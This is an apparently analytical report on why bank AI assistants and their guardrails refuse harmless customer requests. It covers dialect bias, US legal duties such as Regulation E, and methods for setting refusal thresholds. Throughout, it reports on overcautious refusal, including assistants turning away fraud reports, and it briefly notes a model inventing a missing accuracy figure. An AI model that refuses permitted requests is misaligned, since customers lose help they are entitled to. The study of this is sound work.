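Adding dialect examples to the training data addresses the cause most directly. Kim and colleagues trained a small filter on standard English alone and found that its false-positive rates in the five dialects differed from its rate in standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The gap fell to 5.2 points when dialect examples made up 0.5% of the training data, and to 0.1 points when they made up 1%.

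Such a small amount of data may not be enough in practice. The filter classified nearly all the test prompts correctly once it had seen a few dialect examples, but those prompts came from the same machine rewriting as the training prompts, and real customers write less predictably. The results with little or no dialect data also varied greatly between training runs. Still, the experiment suggests that a supplier could make a large improvement without collecting as much text in each dialect as it has in standard English. Azime and colleagues report something similar for African languages, where a small guardrail trained on their data performed competitively with models up to 30 times its size.

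A bank that buys its guardrail may be unable to retrain it, but before signing the contract it can ask the supplier for false-positive and false-negative rates in each dialect and language its customers use, and run its own audit.

Another option is to normalise the message by rewriting it in standard English before it reaches the filter and classifier. The results for Rufus suggest this could help, since the assistant answered most questions correctly when they contained "is". Kim and colleagues propose a related method that adjusts the model's internal representation of dialect text, but they did not test it.

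Rewriting can introduce errors. A model might change who did what in a fraud report, or turn a firm demand for a refund into a polite enquiry. It might also refuse to rewrite the message. HaloGuard reports that translation models sometimes declined to translate harmful text, and that a check designed for English missed one such refusal in Swahili. A model could likewise refuse to rewrite a scam victim's message because it quotes the scammer, so the rewriting step could itself cause a false refusal. The bank should therefore keep the original message for its staff and records, and include the rewriting step in the audit.

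Setting separate thresholds is the quickest change to make, because the guardrail stays the same. In the example at the start, raising the threshold for dialect messages by half a standard deviation would lower their flag rate from 6.7% to 2.3%. If harmful dialect messages also score half a standard deviation higher, their miss rate would become 6.7%, the same as for standard English. If they don't, it would rise to 15.9%.

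Both patterns appear in Kim and colleagues' results for NSFW-T. The last row of the table shows estimated results if each dialect had its own threshold, set to flag 15.6% of harmless prompts. These estimates are approximate because they assume normally distributed scores with equal spread.

| | Standard English | African American English | Chicano English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless flagged, one threshold | 15.6% | 32.4% | 43.8% |
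| Harmful caught, one threshold | 71.6% | 88.1% | 76.1% |
| Harmful caught, separate thresholds | 71.6% | about 73% | about 44% |

A separate threshold for African American English would bring both error rates close to those for standard English, but one for Chicano English would stop the extra false flags only by letting through more than half of the harmful prompts. Sabadin and colleagues point out that lowering a filter's sensitivity for one dialect also reduces protection for that dialect's speakers, and argue that a fix for false flags is incomplete until someone has measured its effect on missed harmful prompts.

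The method also requires the bank to know which dialect a message is in. Many people mix dialects or switch between them, and a short message may not show which one the customer is using. A program that classifies messages by dialect will make mistakes, and it may in effect be classifying customers by race or origin, which raises questions under discrimination law. Fraudsters could also exploit the method by writing in whichever dialect has the most lenient threshold.

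Setting a separate threshold for each language avoids some of these difficulties, because software can usually tell Tamil from English and customers often choose a language in the app. But this would not fix a guardrail like HaloGuard, which makes more errors of both kinds in Tamil's language group.

Where the guardrail can't separate harmless from harmful messages well enough, a bank can change what happens after a flag. Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to reviewers who speak them, instead of acting on them automatically. A wrongly flagged customer could then reach someone who can help, if the bank has such staff available when the message arrives. Those customers would still wait longer than people who write in standard English, so the bank should compare both refusals and waiting times between the groups.

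## Legal duties that a refusal or a wrong answer can breach

A US bank can break the law if its assistant refuses a request or answers one wrongly. No federal law bans false refusals, but a refusal can keep a bank from meeting a duty to the customer, such as investigating a disputed payment. Regulators have enforced some of these duties against firms that used automated systems. Others would apply to an assistant only by inference from general rules.

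| What the assistant does | Law that may apply | Support for applying it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a report of an unauthorised payment | Regulation E | Detailed rule text; settlements over a fraud filter and template replies |
| Refuses customers who then lose money | Ban on unfair practices (part of UDAAP) | The same settlements |
| Refuses speakers of one dialect more often | Credit-discrimination law | Inference, and weaker since July 2026 |
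| Gives a false answer | Ban on deceptive practices; negligence | Long-standing rules; one decided claim against an airline |
| Recommends an investment | Securities law | Long-standing rules on recommendations |
| Reveals a money-laundering report | Bank Secrecy Act | Explicit ban in the statute |

### Reports of unauthorised payments

Regulation E covers electronic payments from bank accounts, including those by debit card. (A separate law covers credit cards and caps liability for unauthorised use at $50.) How much a customer can lose depends on how soon they report the problem. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits liability to at most $50 for a customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft. A customer who takes longer can be liable for up to $500. Customers have 60 days after the bank sends a statement to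 report any unauthorised payment that appears on it. After that, liability is uncapped for later payments that a timely report would have prevented.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, gives an example. A thief steals a card on Monday, and the customer learns of it that day but reports it only on Friday. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. The customer is liable for $500, which is $50 of the first amount and $450 of the second.

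Suppose the same customer typed a report to the bank's assistant on Wednesday and the assistant refused it. If the message counts as notice, the customer owes $50 and the bank bears $650. If only Friday's report counts, the customer owes $500 and the bank bears $200.

A report can also start an investigation. The CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* normally gives the bank ten business days to decide whether an error occurred. The bank can take up to 45 days, or 90 for some payments such as debit card purchases, if it credits the disputed amount to the account within the first ten business days. If the assistant refuses a report, that first deadline can pass before anyone at the bank knows about it.

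Small differences in wording determine whether these duties apply. "Has my rent gone out?" is a routine question. The bank must treat "What is this $12 payment? I don't recognise it" as a report of an error, because the customer is asking for information to find out whether there has been one. A customer who reports a lost card triggers the investigation duties only if they also say that someone may have used it. An assistant that replies with a general paragraph about card payments could therefore be ignoring a legal notice.

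Regulation E protects customers only against transfers that someone else made without authority. In the US, it probably wouldn't cover the scam victim described earlier, who personally moved £4,000 to a fraudster's account. It would cover a victim who was tricked into revealing a password that the thief then used to make the payment. An assistant may not be able to tell from the first message which of these happened, so it is safer to pass on both kinds of report.

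### Whether a refused message counts as notice

A report typed to an assistant probably counts as notice for limiting the customer's liability, even if the assistant refuses it. Under the rule, the customer must take reasonable steps to give the bank the relevant information, and may do so in writing. No particular employee has to receive it. The commentary adds that notice given in a reasonable way counts even if the customer uses a phone number or address other than the one the bank specified. The customer doesn't need to supply a card number if the bank can identify the account, which it can if the customer has logged in to the app.

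The duty to investigate works differently, because a bank may require customers to report errors to one phone number or address if it has reasonable procedures for referring people who try another route. If the assistant replies "I can't help with that" and stops, the bank will struggle to show that it had such procedures. The bank would be in a much stronger position if the assistant gave the fraud team's number and a button to call it.

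The bank could still argue that the message contained too little detail. A customer who types "I've been robbed" hasn't identified a payment or explained why it is wrong. But if a filter blocks the message, the customer can't add those details, and a court might well decide that the customer had done what was reasonable in the circumstances. The bank would have a stronger argument if the assistant had told the customer whom to call and the customer had waited three days to do it.

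No court appears to have ruled on a case in which an AI assistant refused a customer's error report. The best support for finding a breach comes from the CFPB's *In the Matter of Block, Inc* (2025), a settlement with the company behind the payment app Cash App. The CFPB treated messages that customers sent through the app as valid notices of error, even though Block answered them with automatic templates. It also found that Block had wrongly denied refunds to customers whom fraudsters had tricked into giving access to their accounts.

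### The unfairness test

Refusals that don't breach Regulation E can still be unlawful if they are unfair. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibiting unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts or practices* (2024), a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, customers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FDIC, a US bank regulator, explains how it applies each part of this test in its manual for bank examiners, *Unfair, Deceptive, and Abusive Practices* (2024).

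*Substantial injury* is usually financial, and can be a small loss for many people or a large loss for a few. Trivial harm, speculative harm and annoyance aren't normally enough. A pattern of refused stolen-card reports could easily meet this part of the test if customers lost money during the delay. Refused questions about branch hours probably wouldn't, even if there were many more of them.

The bank would argue that customers could have avoided the harm by phoning. That is a fair argument if the assistant gave them the number and someone answered promptly. But examiners also ask whether the firm unreasonably obstructed its customers. Customers don't choose the bank's filter and can't see why it stopped them, and only their own bank can freeze their card. Harm from soft refusals may be harder to avoid than harm from hard ones, because a customer who receives a paragraph about card safety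 may believe that the bank has logged the report.

Countervailing benefits are the bank's best argument, because filters stop fraud and abuse and, under the manual, the cost of preventing the injury also counts. The result depends on how the regulator describes the practice. The benefits of "using a filter" may well exceed the harm, but the bank has much less to weigh against the harm of "refusing fraud reports without passing them to staff". It could have kept the filter and added a handoff, which would have preserved most of the protection and prevented most of the loss.

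A refusal can also be deceptive. The manual lists failing to provide promised services among practices that may deceive. If a bank advertises that customers can report fraud to its assistant at any hour, but the assistant refuses those reports, a regulator could object to the advertisement without having to prove substantial injury.

The ban on abusive practices covers firms that take unreasonable advantage of customers' inability to protect their own interests. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that the CFPB withdrew its 2023 policy statement on how it identifies such practices. The definition in the statute still applies.

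### Actions over automated refusals

No regulator appears to have taken action against a financial firm because an AI assistant refused to help a customer. The nearest precedents are the Block settlement and the CFPB's *In the Matter of Bank of America, N.A.* (2022), and neither company admitted the findings.

The Bank of America case concerned prepaid cards for unemployment benefits. From September 2020 to June 2021, the bank ran cardholders' reports of unauthorised payments through an automated fraud filter with three indicators. If a report met any of them, the bank decided that no error had occurred and usually froze or blocked the account. It rejected about 188,000 reports this way without further investigation. Some cardholders went months without their benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their cars.

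The CFPB found that the bank's investigations breached Regulation E. It also found that the bank's use of the filter on California cardholders was unfair. Those customers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury because the bank generally told them to verify their identity with a state agency, which in August 2020 was answering and resolving only 1% of calls. The bank also knew, or should have known, that the filter would sometimes be wrong. It paid the CFPB a $100 million penalty and agreed not to reject a cardholder's report or freeze an account solely because of an automated filter.

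In the same case, the CFPB also treated obstacles to reporting as an unfair practice in their own right, which is closer to an assistant refusing to take a report. The bank required Californians to report by phone, but in May and June 2020 cardholders waited nearly two hours on average for the only team that could accept a report.

Block's written replies created obstacles for customers. In some templates, Block asked for information that Regulation E doesn't require, and it dropped cases if customers didn't supply it. In others, it told customers that nothing more could be done and that it would close the case, although it had not dealt with the problem. These replies resemble soft and hard refusals. Until February 2021, Cash App also had no live phone support, and the number printed on its cards led to a recording. Some customers searched online for another number and reached fraudsters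 posing as Cash App staff.

In *Block, Inc*, the CFPB found that the company's failure to provide effective customer service was unfair. Block had to pay a $55 million penalty and between $75 million and $120 million in redress. The finding is the most direct precedent for applying the unfairness test to an assistant.

Both cases were extreme. Bank of America let a filter decide claims, and Block left customers with no effective way to get help. An assistant that wrongly refuses 2% of fraud reports but hands the customer to staff each time would be much harder to call unfair. The settlements also give little guidance on the third part of the test, because the CFPB dismissed the countervailing benefits in a sentence or two. The agency's press release, *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*, acknowledges that many criminals were filing false claims, so the bank's filter presumably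 stopped some fraud, but the order doesn't compare that benefit with the harm.

### Who enforces these duties now

The CFPB has become less likely to take enforcement action since 2025. Covington's *Funding Haze and Deregulatory Pursuits* (2026), a law firm analysis, reports that the agency's staff fell from 1,700 to about 1,300 by early December 2025 and predicts less enforcement and supervision in 2026. The agency has also released some firms from earlier orders. Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early* describes the end of an order against Apple over customer service failures for its credit card and one against US Bank over unemployment benefit claims. *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (Hill, 2026) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, ended its own order against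 Bank of America over the benefit cards in June 2026.

The CFPB still exists, however. In September 2026, a third federal judge ruled that the administration's attempt to halt the agency's funding was unlawful (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). Releasing a firm from an order doesn't change Regulation E or the unfairness test, and future CFPB leaders could enforce both more actively.

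States have filled part of the gap. In July 2026, 46 of them settled with Block for $45 million, resolving claims in California under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws (California Attorney General, *Consumers Were Left High and Dry*, 2026). Block committed to providing 24-hour phone support and investigating fraud claims (Riley and Kibuuka, *Cash App Parent Company to Pay $45 Million to 46 States*, 2026). States have less power over national banks, which include most of the largest banks. States can enforce the CFPB's regulations against national banks but can't sue them directly under the federal ban on unfair practices.

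Customers can also sue under the statute behind Regulation E and under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The federal UDAAP ban doesn't let them sue, so a customer who suffers an unfair refusal that those two statutes don't cover has to rely on state law or a regulator.

### Unequal refusals and credit discrimination

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds that include race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. It covers loan applications and existing loans and credit cards, but not ordinary deposit accounts. The Act could apply if an assistant refused to explain mortgages to one racial group more often than to others, but it would not apply to the same disparity in refusals to unfreeze debit cards. In 2022, the CFPB tried to extend protection to deposit accounts by treating discrimination as an unfair practice, but a federal court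 in Texas rejected that approach in 2023.

A customer's dialect or language can be a proxy for race or national origin, which the Act protects, although neither dialect nor language is itself a protected trait. A filter that flags harmless messages more often when they are in African American English will mostly affect Black customers, and an assistant that turns away messages in Spanish will mostly affect people with roots in Latin America. Whether that is unlawful depends largely on whether the lender meant to treat the group differently.

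Deliberately using a proxy for a protected trait is intentional discrimination. In 2023, the CFPB found that Citibank had singled out credit card applicants whose surnames ended in "-ian" or "-yan", which the bank took as a sign of Armenian origin. Orrick's *CFPB terminates 2023 consent order against national bank* (2025) reports that the bank had to pay a $24.5 million penalty and $1.4 million in redress, and that the CFPB ended the order about three years early, in October 2025. A bank would be doing much the same thing if it tuned its filter to a dialect to deter Black applicants, but it would lack that intent if it merely bought a filter with uneven error rates.

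The second situation involves disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a protected group and the lender can't justify it. Stopping fraud is a legitimate reason to use a filter, but a claimant could argue that the bank had a less discriminatory way to stop it. The claimant might use evidence like Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which a small amount of dialect text in the training data nearly removed the gap in false flags.

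That argument is now much weaker under federal law. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes changes the CFPB published in April to the rule that implements the Act. One effectively ends disparate-impact liability. Another narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, which now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate rather than on whether a customer is left with a negative impression. Under the earlier standard, an applicant might have argued that repeated requests to "please use standard English" would put off a reasonable person of their background. A generic refusal that mentions no group is very unlikely to count as discouragement under the new one.

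The CFPB adopted the rule as proposed even though most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. Courts interpret the Act for themselves, however, and according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether they will agree with the agency.

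Two lawsuits now challenge the rule (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). They object to the changes on disparate impact and discouragement, and to new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. If the challengers win, banks could again face claims over uneven refusals under the earlier standards.

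Other laws still recognise disparate impact. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows such claims. New Jersey also has a disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association is challenging in court. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement in 2025 with Earnest, a student lender, after alleging among other things that its automated underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

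All these precedents concern decisions about who gets credit and on what terms. Extending them to an assistant that refuses to answer questions about credit is an inference. That inference is strongest when a refusal keeps someone from applying for credit and weakest when it only delays an answer.

### Liability for false answers

The best-known decision on a chatbot's mistakes is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

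Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline had to take reasonable care that the information there was accurate. It also found that Moffatt, the passenger, had no reason to know that one page of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

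The decision concerned an airline and doesn't bind US courts or even other courts in Canada. But its reasoning would apply easily to a bank whose assistant wrongly tells a customer that a mortgage has no early repayment charge.

US regulators could reach the same result through the ban on deception. The FDIC's examiners ask whether a statement is likely to mislead, whether the customer's understanding of it was reasonable, and whether it mattered to the customer's decision, as information about costs generally does. The regulator doesn't have to show that the bank meant to deceive. A notice that the assistant "can make mistakes" may not help much, because the FDIC's manual says fine print is generally not enough to correct a prominent misleading statement. The manual also says that later truthful disclosures don't cure a deceptive act, which would fit the link to the correct policy in Moffatt.

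Deception is easier to prove than unfairness, because it doesn't require showing substantial injury or weighing harms against benefits. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer refusals to answers that might be wrong, even when the refusals harm customers more in total. That preference makes little sense for a disputed payment, where Regulation E requires the bank to act.

Some replies are both a refusal and a wrong answer. Block's templates often misstated customers' rights to have errors investigated, so customers received a refusal and a false reason for it. An assistant makes the same two errors when it tells a customer "this payment can't be disputed" and the payment can be.

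An assistant can also deny credit by accident. If a customer describes their income and asks whether they could get a loan, and the assistant evaluates the details and replies that they wouldn't qualify, that reply may count as turning down an application under Regulation B. The bank would then owe the customer a formal notice, usually within 30 days. The assistant can avoid this by explaining the general criteria and how to apply.

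### The advice boundary

A correct answer can still be unlawful if it amounts to advice that the firm isn't authorised to give or that doesn't meet the required standard. In the US, this matters most for securities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. To decide whether a communication is a recommendation, the SEC considers whether it could reasonably be viewed as a call to action and how closely it is tailored to the customer. A separate law regulates paid investment advisers. It largely exempts banks but can cover their affiliates.

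Explaining what a bond fund is, or why people diversify, is general information. Telling a customer "At your age, you should move your savings into this fund" is very probably a recommendation. Many questions fall between the two, such as when a customer gives their age and savings and asks how people in their position usually invest. The more of those details the assistant uses, the closer its reply comes to personal advice.

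These rules apply to firms whether a person or a program makes the recommendation, and the SEC has long supervised "robo-advisers", which manage portfolios automatically. How the boundary applies to an open-ended conversation with a bank's assistant is less settled.

The SEC's rules restrict much less than a filter that blocks anything resembling "financial advice". They don't stop an assistant from explaining how fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages differ, what a late payment costs, or whether the bank's refund policy covers a scam, though a bank may have other reasons to restrict some of those answers.

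### Refusals a bank may not explain

US banks must report suspected money laundering to the Treasury. The Bank Secrecy Act forbids a bank and its staff to tell anyone involved in a transaction that they have reported it, and the accompanying rules also protect information that would reveal a report's existence. Breaking this ban, often called the tipping-off ban, can be a crime. An assistant must therefore refuse to answer a customer who asks, "Have you reported me?"

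The way an assistant refuses can reveal that a report exists. If it normally explains why a payment is on hold but says "I can't discuss this" whenever there is a report, customers could soon work out what the refusal means. A safer design gives the same neutral reply to every question about a held payment and keeps the assistant from accessing the reports, so that no prompt can extract them.

The ban restricts what the bank says about the report and doesn't excuse it from its other duties. If a customer says that a thief made the payment, the bank still has to accept the claim and investigate it under Regulation E. An assistant that refuses to answer any question once an account is under suspicion would refuse more than the law requires, and some of the customers it turned away would be victims whose accounts a criminal had used.

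## How to set a refusal threshold

The law requires the assistant to refuse a few requests, such as those about money-laundering reports. For most other requests, the bank has to decide how likely harm must be before its assistant refuses. That threshold depends on the consequences of refusing a harmless request and of answering a harmful one.

### The cost rule

Suppose a message has a probability *p* of being harmful. Let c_R be the cost of refusing a harmless request and c_A the cost of answering a harmful one. Refusing the message has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c_R, and answering it has an expected cost of *p* × c_A. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

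*p* > c_R / (c_R + c_A)

If a false refusal costs £5 and a harmful answer costs £495, the assistant should refuse any message with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. Most messages just above that threshold are harmless, but refusing them still costs less on average than answering them. Elkan (2001) derives a general version of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and notes that a bank can likewise reasonably decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

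The cost of a false refusal, c_R, should include the customer's expected loss from delay or giving up, staff time if the customer phones instead, and legal liability if the refusal breaches a duty. A bank that counts only its own costs will set c_R too low, because the customer bears most of the loss.

The cost of a harmful answer should include losses to customers, the bank and third parties, plus penalties and the cost of remediation. It should include only harm that the answer makes possible. If later checks stop 80% of the harmful messages that a filter misses, each miss costs, on average, about a fifth of the full damage.

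Elkan warns that all the costs must be measured from the same baseline. A bank counts the same loss twice if it records £94 as the cost of refusing a stolen-card report and again as the benefit of accepting one. If a harmful answer costs £1,000, this mistake raises the threshold from 8.6% to 15.8%.

### Turning scores into probabilities

A guardrail's score can serve as the probability in the rule only if the guardrail is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the messages scoring 0.1 are harmful, about 20% of those scoring 0.2, and so on.

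Many guardrails are poorly calibrated. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine on 12 datasets. For each guardrail, they grouped predictions by confidence, then averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Even the best guardrail for customers' messages, WildGuard, had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points. Several guardrails were more than 90% confident in most of their predictions, including many wrong ones.

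A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a constant fitted to labelled examples. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that this cut one newer guardrail's calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. It would do little for the study's other guardrail, which reasons in text before giving a verdict. 99.8% of that guardrail's scores were at zero or one, which left almost no range in which to set a threshold. When the researchers limited false positives to 1%, it caught only about a tenth as many harmful messages as before. A bank should therefore check the spread of a guardrail's scores before buying it.

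Scores also depend on how common harmful messages were in the training data. Suppose a guardrail trained on messages that were half harmful gives a new message a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1 that it is harmful. If only 0.1% of the bank's real traffic is harmful, the odds that a random message is harmful are 1 to 999, instead of 1 to 1 as in training. The corrected odds for the new message are then 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. This is below the 1% threshold above, so the assistant should answer. Elkan proves that this correction is valid if harmful and harmless messages each look the same in training as in live traffic and only their proportions differ.

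### Comparing two settings

A bank can also choose between thresholds by counting errors, which doesn't require calibrated scores. The table adds a looser and a tighter setting to the earlier example, in which a filter screens a million messages and 1,000 of them are harmful.

| Setting | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages refused |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter: 97% caught, 5% falsely flagged | 30 | 49,950 |
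| Original: 95% caught, 2% falsely flagged | 50 | 19,980 |
| Looser: 90% caught, 0.5% falsely flagged | 100 | 4,995 |

The looser setting misses 50 more harmful messages than the original but refuses 14,985 fewer harmless ones, or about 300 fewer for each extra miss. It is therefore better unless a miss costs more than about 300 times as much as a false refusal. If a false refusal costs customers an average of £3.11, as it did for Assistant A in the earlier example, the break-even cost of a miss is about £930.

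This calculation is the cost rule in another form. The two settings treat 15,035 messages differently, and 50 of those, or 0.33%, are harmful. If a miss costs 300 times as much as a false refusal, the rule gives a threshold of 1/301, which is also 0.33%.

Each further tightening tends to add more false refusals for every miss it prevents. Moving from the original setting to the tighter one prevents 20 misses but adds 29,970 false refusals, so it is worthwhile only if a miss costs at least 1,500 times as much as a false refusal.

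The break-even point also depends on how common harmful messages are. If they made up 1% of traffic, the looser setting would spare only about 30 harmless messages from refusal for each extra harmful message it missed, and the bank would have a much stronger case for the original setting. If they made up 0.01%, it would spare about 3,000.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

If the assistant can pass a message to a member of staff, it has a third option besides answering and refusing. Under the standard rule, from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), it hands the message over when the expected cost of the best automatic decision exceeds the cost of the handoff. (In this literature, "reject" means that the classifier declines to decide, which corresponds to a handoff here.)

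Let *h* be the cost of a handoff, including staff time and the customer's wait, and suppose that staff always decide correctly. Answering costs less than a handoff when *p* × c_A is less than *h*, which means *p* is below *h*/c_A. Refusing costs less when (1 − *p*) × c_R is less than *h*, which means *p* is above 1 − *h*/c_R. The assistant should answer when *p* is below the lower threshold, refuse when it is above the upper one, and hand the request to staff when it is in between.

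For example, suppose a false refusal costs £20 and a harmful answer costs £1,000. If the assistant can't hand the customer over to staff, it should refuse when the probability that an answer would be harmful is above about 2%. The next table shows how handoffs change this threshold.

| Cost of a handoff | Answer below | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|
| £5 | 0.5% | 75% |
| £10 | 1% | 50% |
| £15 | 1.5% | 25% |

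With a £5 handoff, a message with a 10% chance of being harmful goes to a person, who will usually find it harmless and help. Without handoffs, the assistant would refuse it. As handoffs become more expensive, the range of risks that justify one narrows, until at about £19.60 only the 2% threshold is left. Above that price, handoffs aren't worthwhile.

A handoff costs more when staff are busy, because each new case delays everyone behind it. It might cost £5 on a quiet day and £15 on a busy one. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models a team that reviews cases from an automated system, and proves that the best policy escalates fewer cases as the queue grows. The system in that model can't refuse a case, so it has only one threshold, between handling a case itself and escalating it. In Chow's version, a longer queue moves both thresholds: the assistant answers some riskier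 messages without review and refuses some that a person would have cleared.

A bank may find it easier to limit handoffs than to price them. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) shows that if staff can take only a fixed share of cases and both errors cost the same, the system should pass on the cases it is least certain about, those with a probability closest to 50%. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the best strategy is a cut-off on expected cost whether the operator prices handoffs, limits their number, or limits the error rate on the remaining cases.

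Some companies already adjust their cut-offs to staffing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives the example of OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company that can change its customer-service agents' escalation rules when staff are short. A bank shouldn't do this for reports of unauthorised payments, because its duty to investigate them doesn't depend on how busy the fraud team is.

No threshold can make up for a team that is much too small. Suppose a bank's safety policy requires staff to review 6,000 cases a month, but they can handle only 5,000. Wang and Rachev show that the bank must then either break its policy or let the queue grow without limit. It could hire more staff, improve the filter, or turn away more cases automatically, though that last option would increase false refusals.

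The number of handoffs to reviewers is hard to predict from tests. The guardrail in *UniGuard* (2026) decides a case itself only when its confidence reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that a version without their calibration method would decide at least 80% of the development cases. On three new test sets, that version decided only 34% to 42%, so 58% to 66% would have gone to reviewers. A bank that had hired staff to review 20% would have had about three times as many cases as it expected.

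Some systems have no separate score and let the language model decide when to involve a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on tasks that included loan approvals, and told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Thresholds differed widely even within one model family. GPT-5-mini handed half of its cases to a person when accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%.

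Telling a model the costs doesn't reliably correct this. When a wrong decision costs four times as much as an escalation, a model should escalate if its accuracy is below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 62% of cases without cost information, 64% with it, and 79% when it also reasoned step by step. After training on worked calculations, it was right almost every time if it was given the accuracy figure. Without the figure, it made one up, and its success rate fell to about 84%. A bank that relies on an instruction such as "escalate if unsure" should measure how it affects the model's decisions.

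### One threshold per type of request

The refusal threshold should vary by request because both costs depend on what the customer wants. The figures below are illustrative. "Harm" here includes any reason the assistant shouldn't help, such as not being authorised to give the advice requested.

| Request | Possible harm | Cost of a false refusal | Cost of helping wrongly | Cost of a handoff | Help below | Refuse above |
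|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card theft: freeze the card | Someone freezes another person's card | £94 | £20 | £15 | 75% | 84% |
| Fee question | The sender is probing the bank's systems | £5 | £100 | £3 | 3% | 40% |
| Investment choice | The reply is unauthorised advice | £10 | £1,000 | £8 | 0.8% | 20% |
| Account change: new phone number | A thief takes over the account | £15 | £5,000 | £6 | 0.12% | 60% |

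The assistant should freeze a card even if the report is probably false, because the owner can unfreeze it. It should refer a request to change a phone number to staff at even a slight sign of fraud.

If the bank instead refused every request with more than a 1% chance of harm, it would be too strict with some requests and too lenient with others. It would refuse a stolen-card report with a 5% chance of being false, even though refusing has an expected cost of £89 and freezing the card has an expected cost of £1. It would also accept a change of phone number with a 0.8% chance of being a takeover attempt, even though accepting has an expected cost of £40 and a handoff has an expected cost of £6.

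For payments, the threshold should also depend on the amount. In Elkan's example, refusing a legitimate card payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud exceeds 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment if it exceeds 3.8%.

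Errors in probability estimates are another reason to use several thresholds. Chow's rule gives the best results only if the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the estimates contain errors, a separate threshold for each class of case can do better. Its experiments used remote-sensing images, but the argument applies to any classifier, including a guardrail that overestimates the risk of fraud reports.

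A thief could try to get a more lenient threshold by describing an account change as a card-theft report. The bank can prevent this by tying each threshold to the action the assistant is about to take. The lenient threshold would then let the assistant freeze the card, but not change the phone number or send a new card to a different address.

### Capping an error rate

A bank that can't agree on costs can instead set a limit on one type of error. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to limit false positives, which are harmless messages that get blocked. The method uses a set of *n* messages known to be harmless and counts how many of them, *k*, score at least as high as the new message. It blocks the new message if (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no higher than the chosen limit.

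For example, with 999 harmless messages and a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks a new message only if at most nine of the 999 score at least as high. If the new message is also harmless and comes from the same mix as the others, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000, so it has at most a 1% chance of being in the top ten.

The method works even if scores are poorly calibrated, because it uses only their order. But it doesn't limit misses. Bista and colleagues tested it on emails, with a 1% limit on legitimate messages flagged as phishing or spam. With Claude Sonnet 4, a threshold chosen in the usual way flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails and caught 93.8% of bad ones. The new method cut false flags to 0.8%, but the share caught fell to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, the share caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, largely because the model gave only ten different scores, which left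 few places to put a threshold. The researchers say they would reject GPT-4o's scores for this purpose. Averaging three of its scores for each email produced more distinct values and raised the share caught to 73.2%.

Bista and colleagues also propose a graded response. A message clears automatically if its result is above 10%, goes to an analyst between 1% and 10%, goes to a specialist between 0.5% and 1%, and is reversibly blocked at 0.5% or below. This resembles Chow's rule with two levels of staff. But with a 10% limit, up to 99,900 of the 999,000 harmless messages in the earlier example could go to staff or be blocked, so a bank would probably need a much lower limit.

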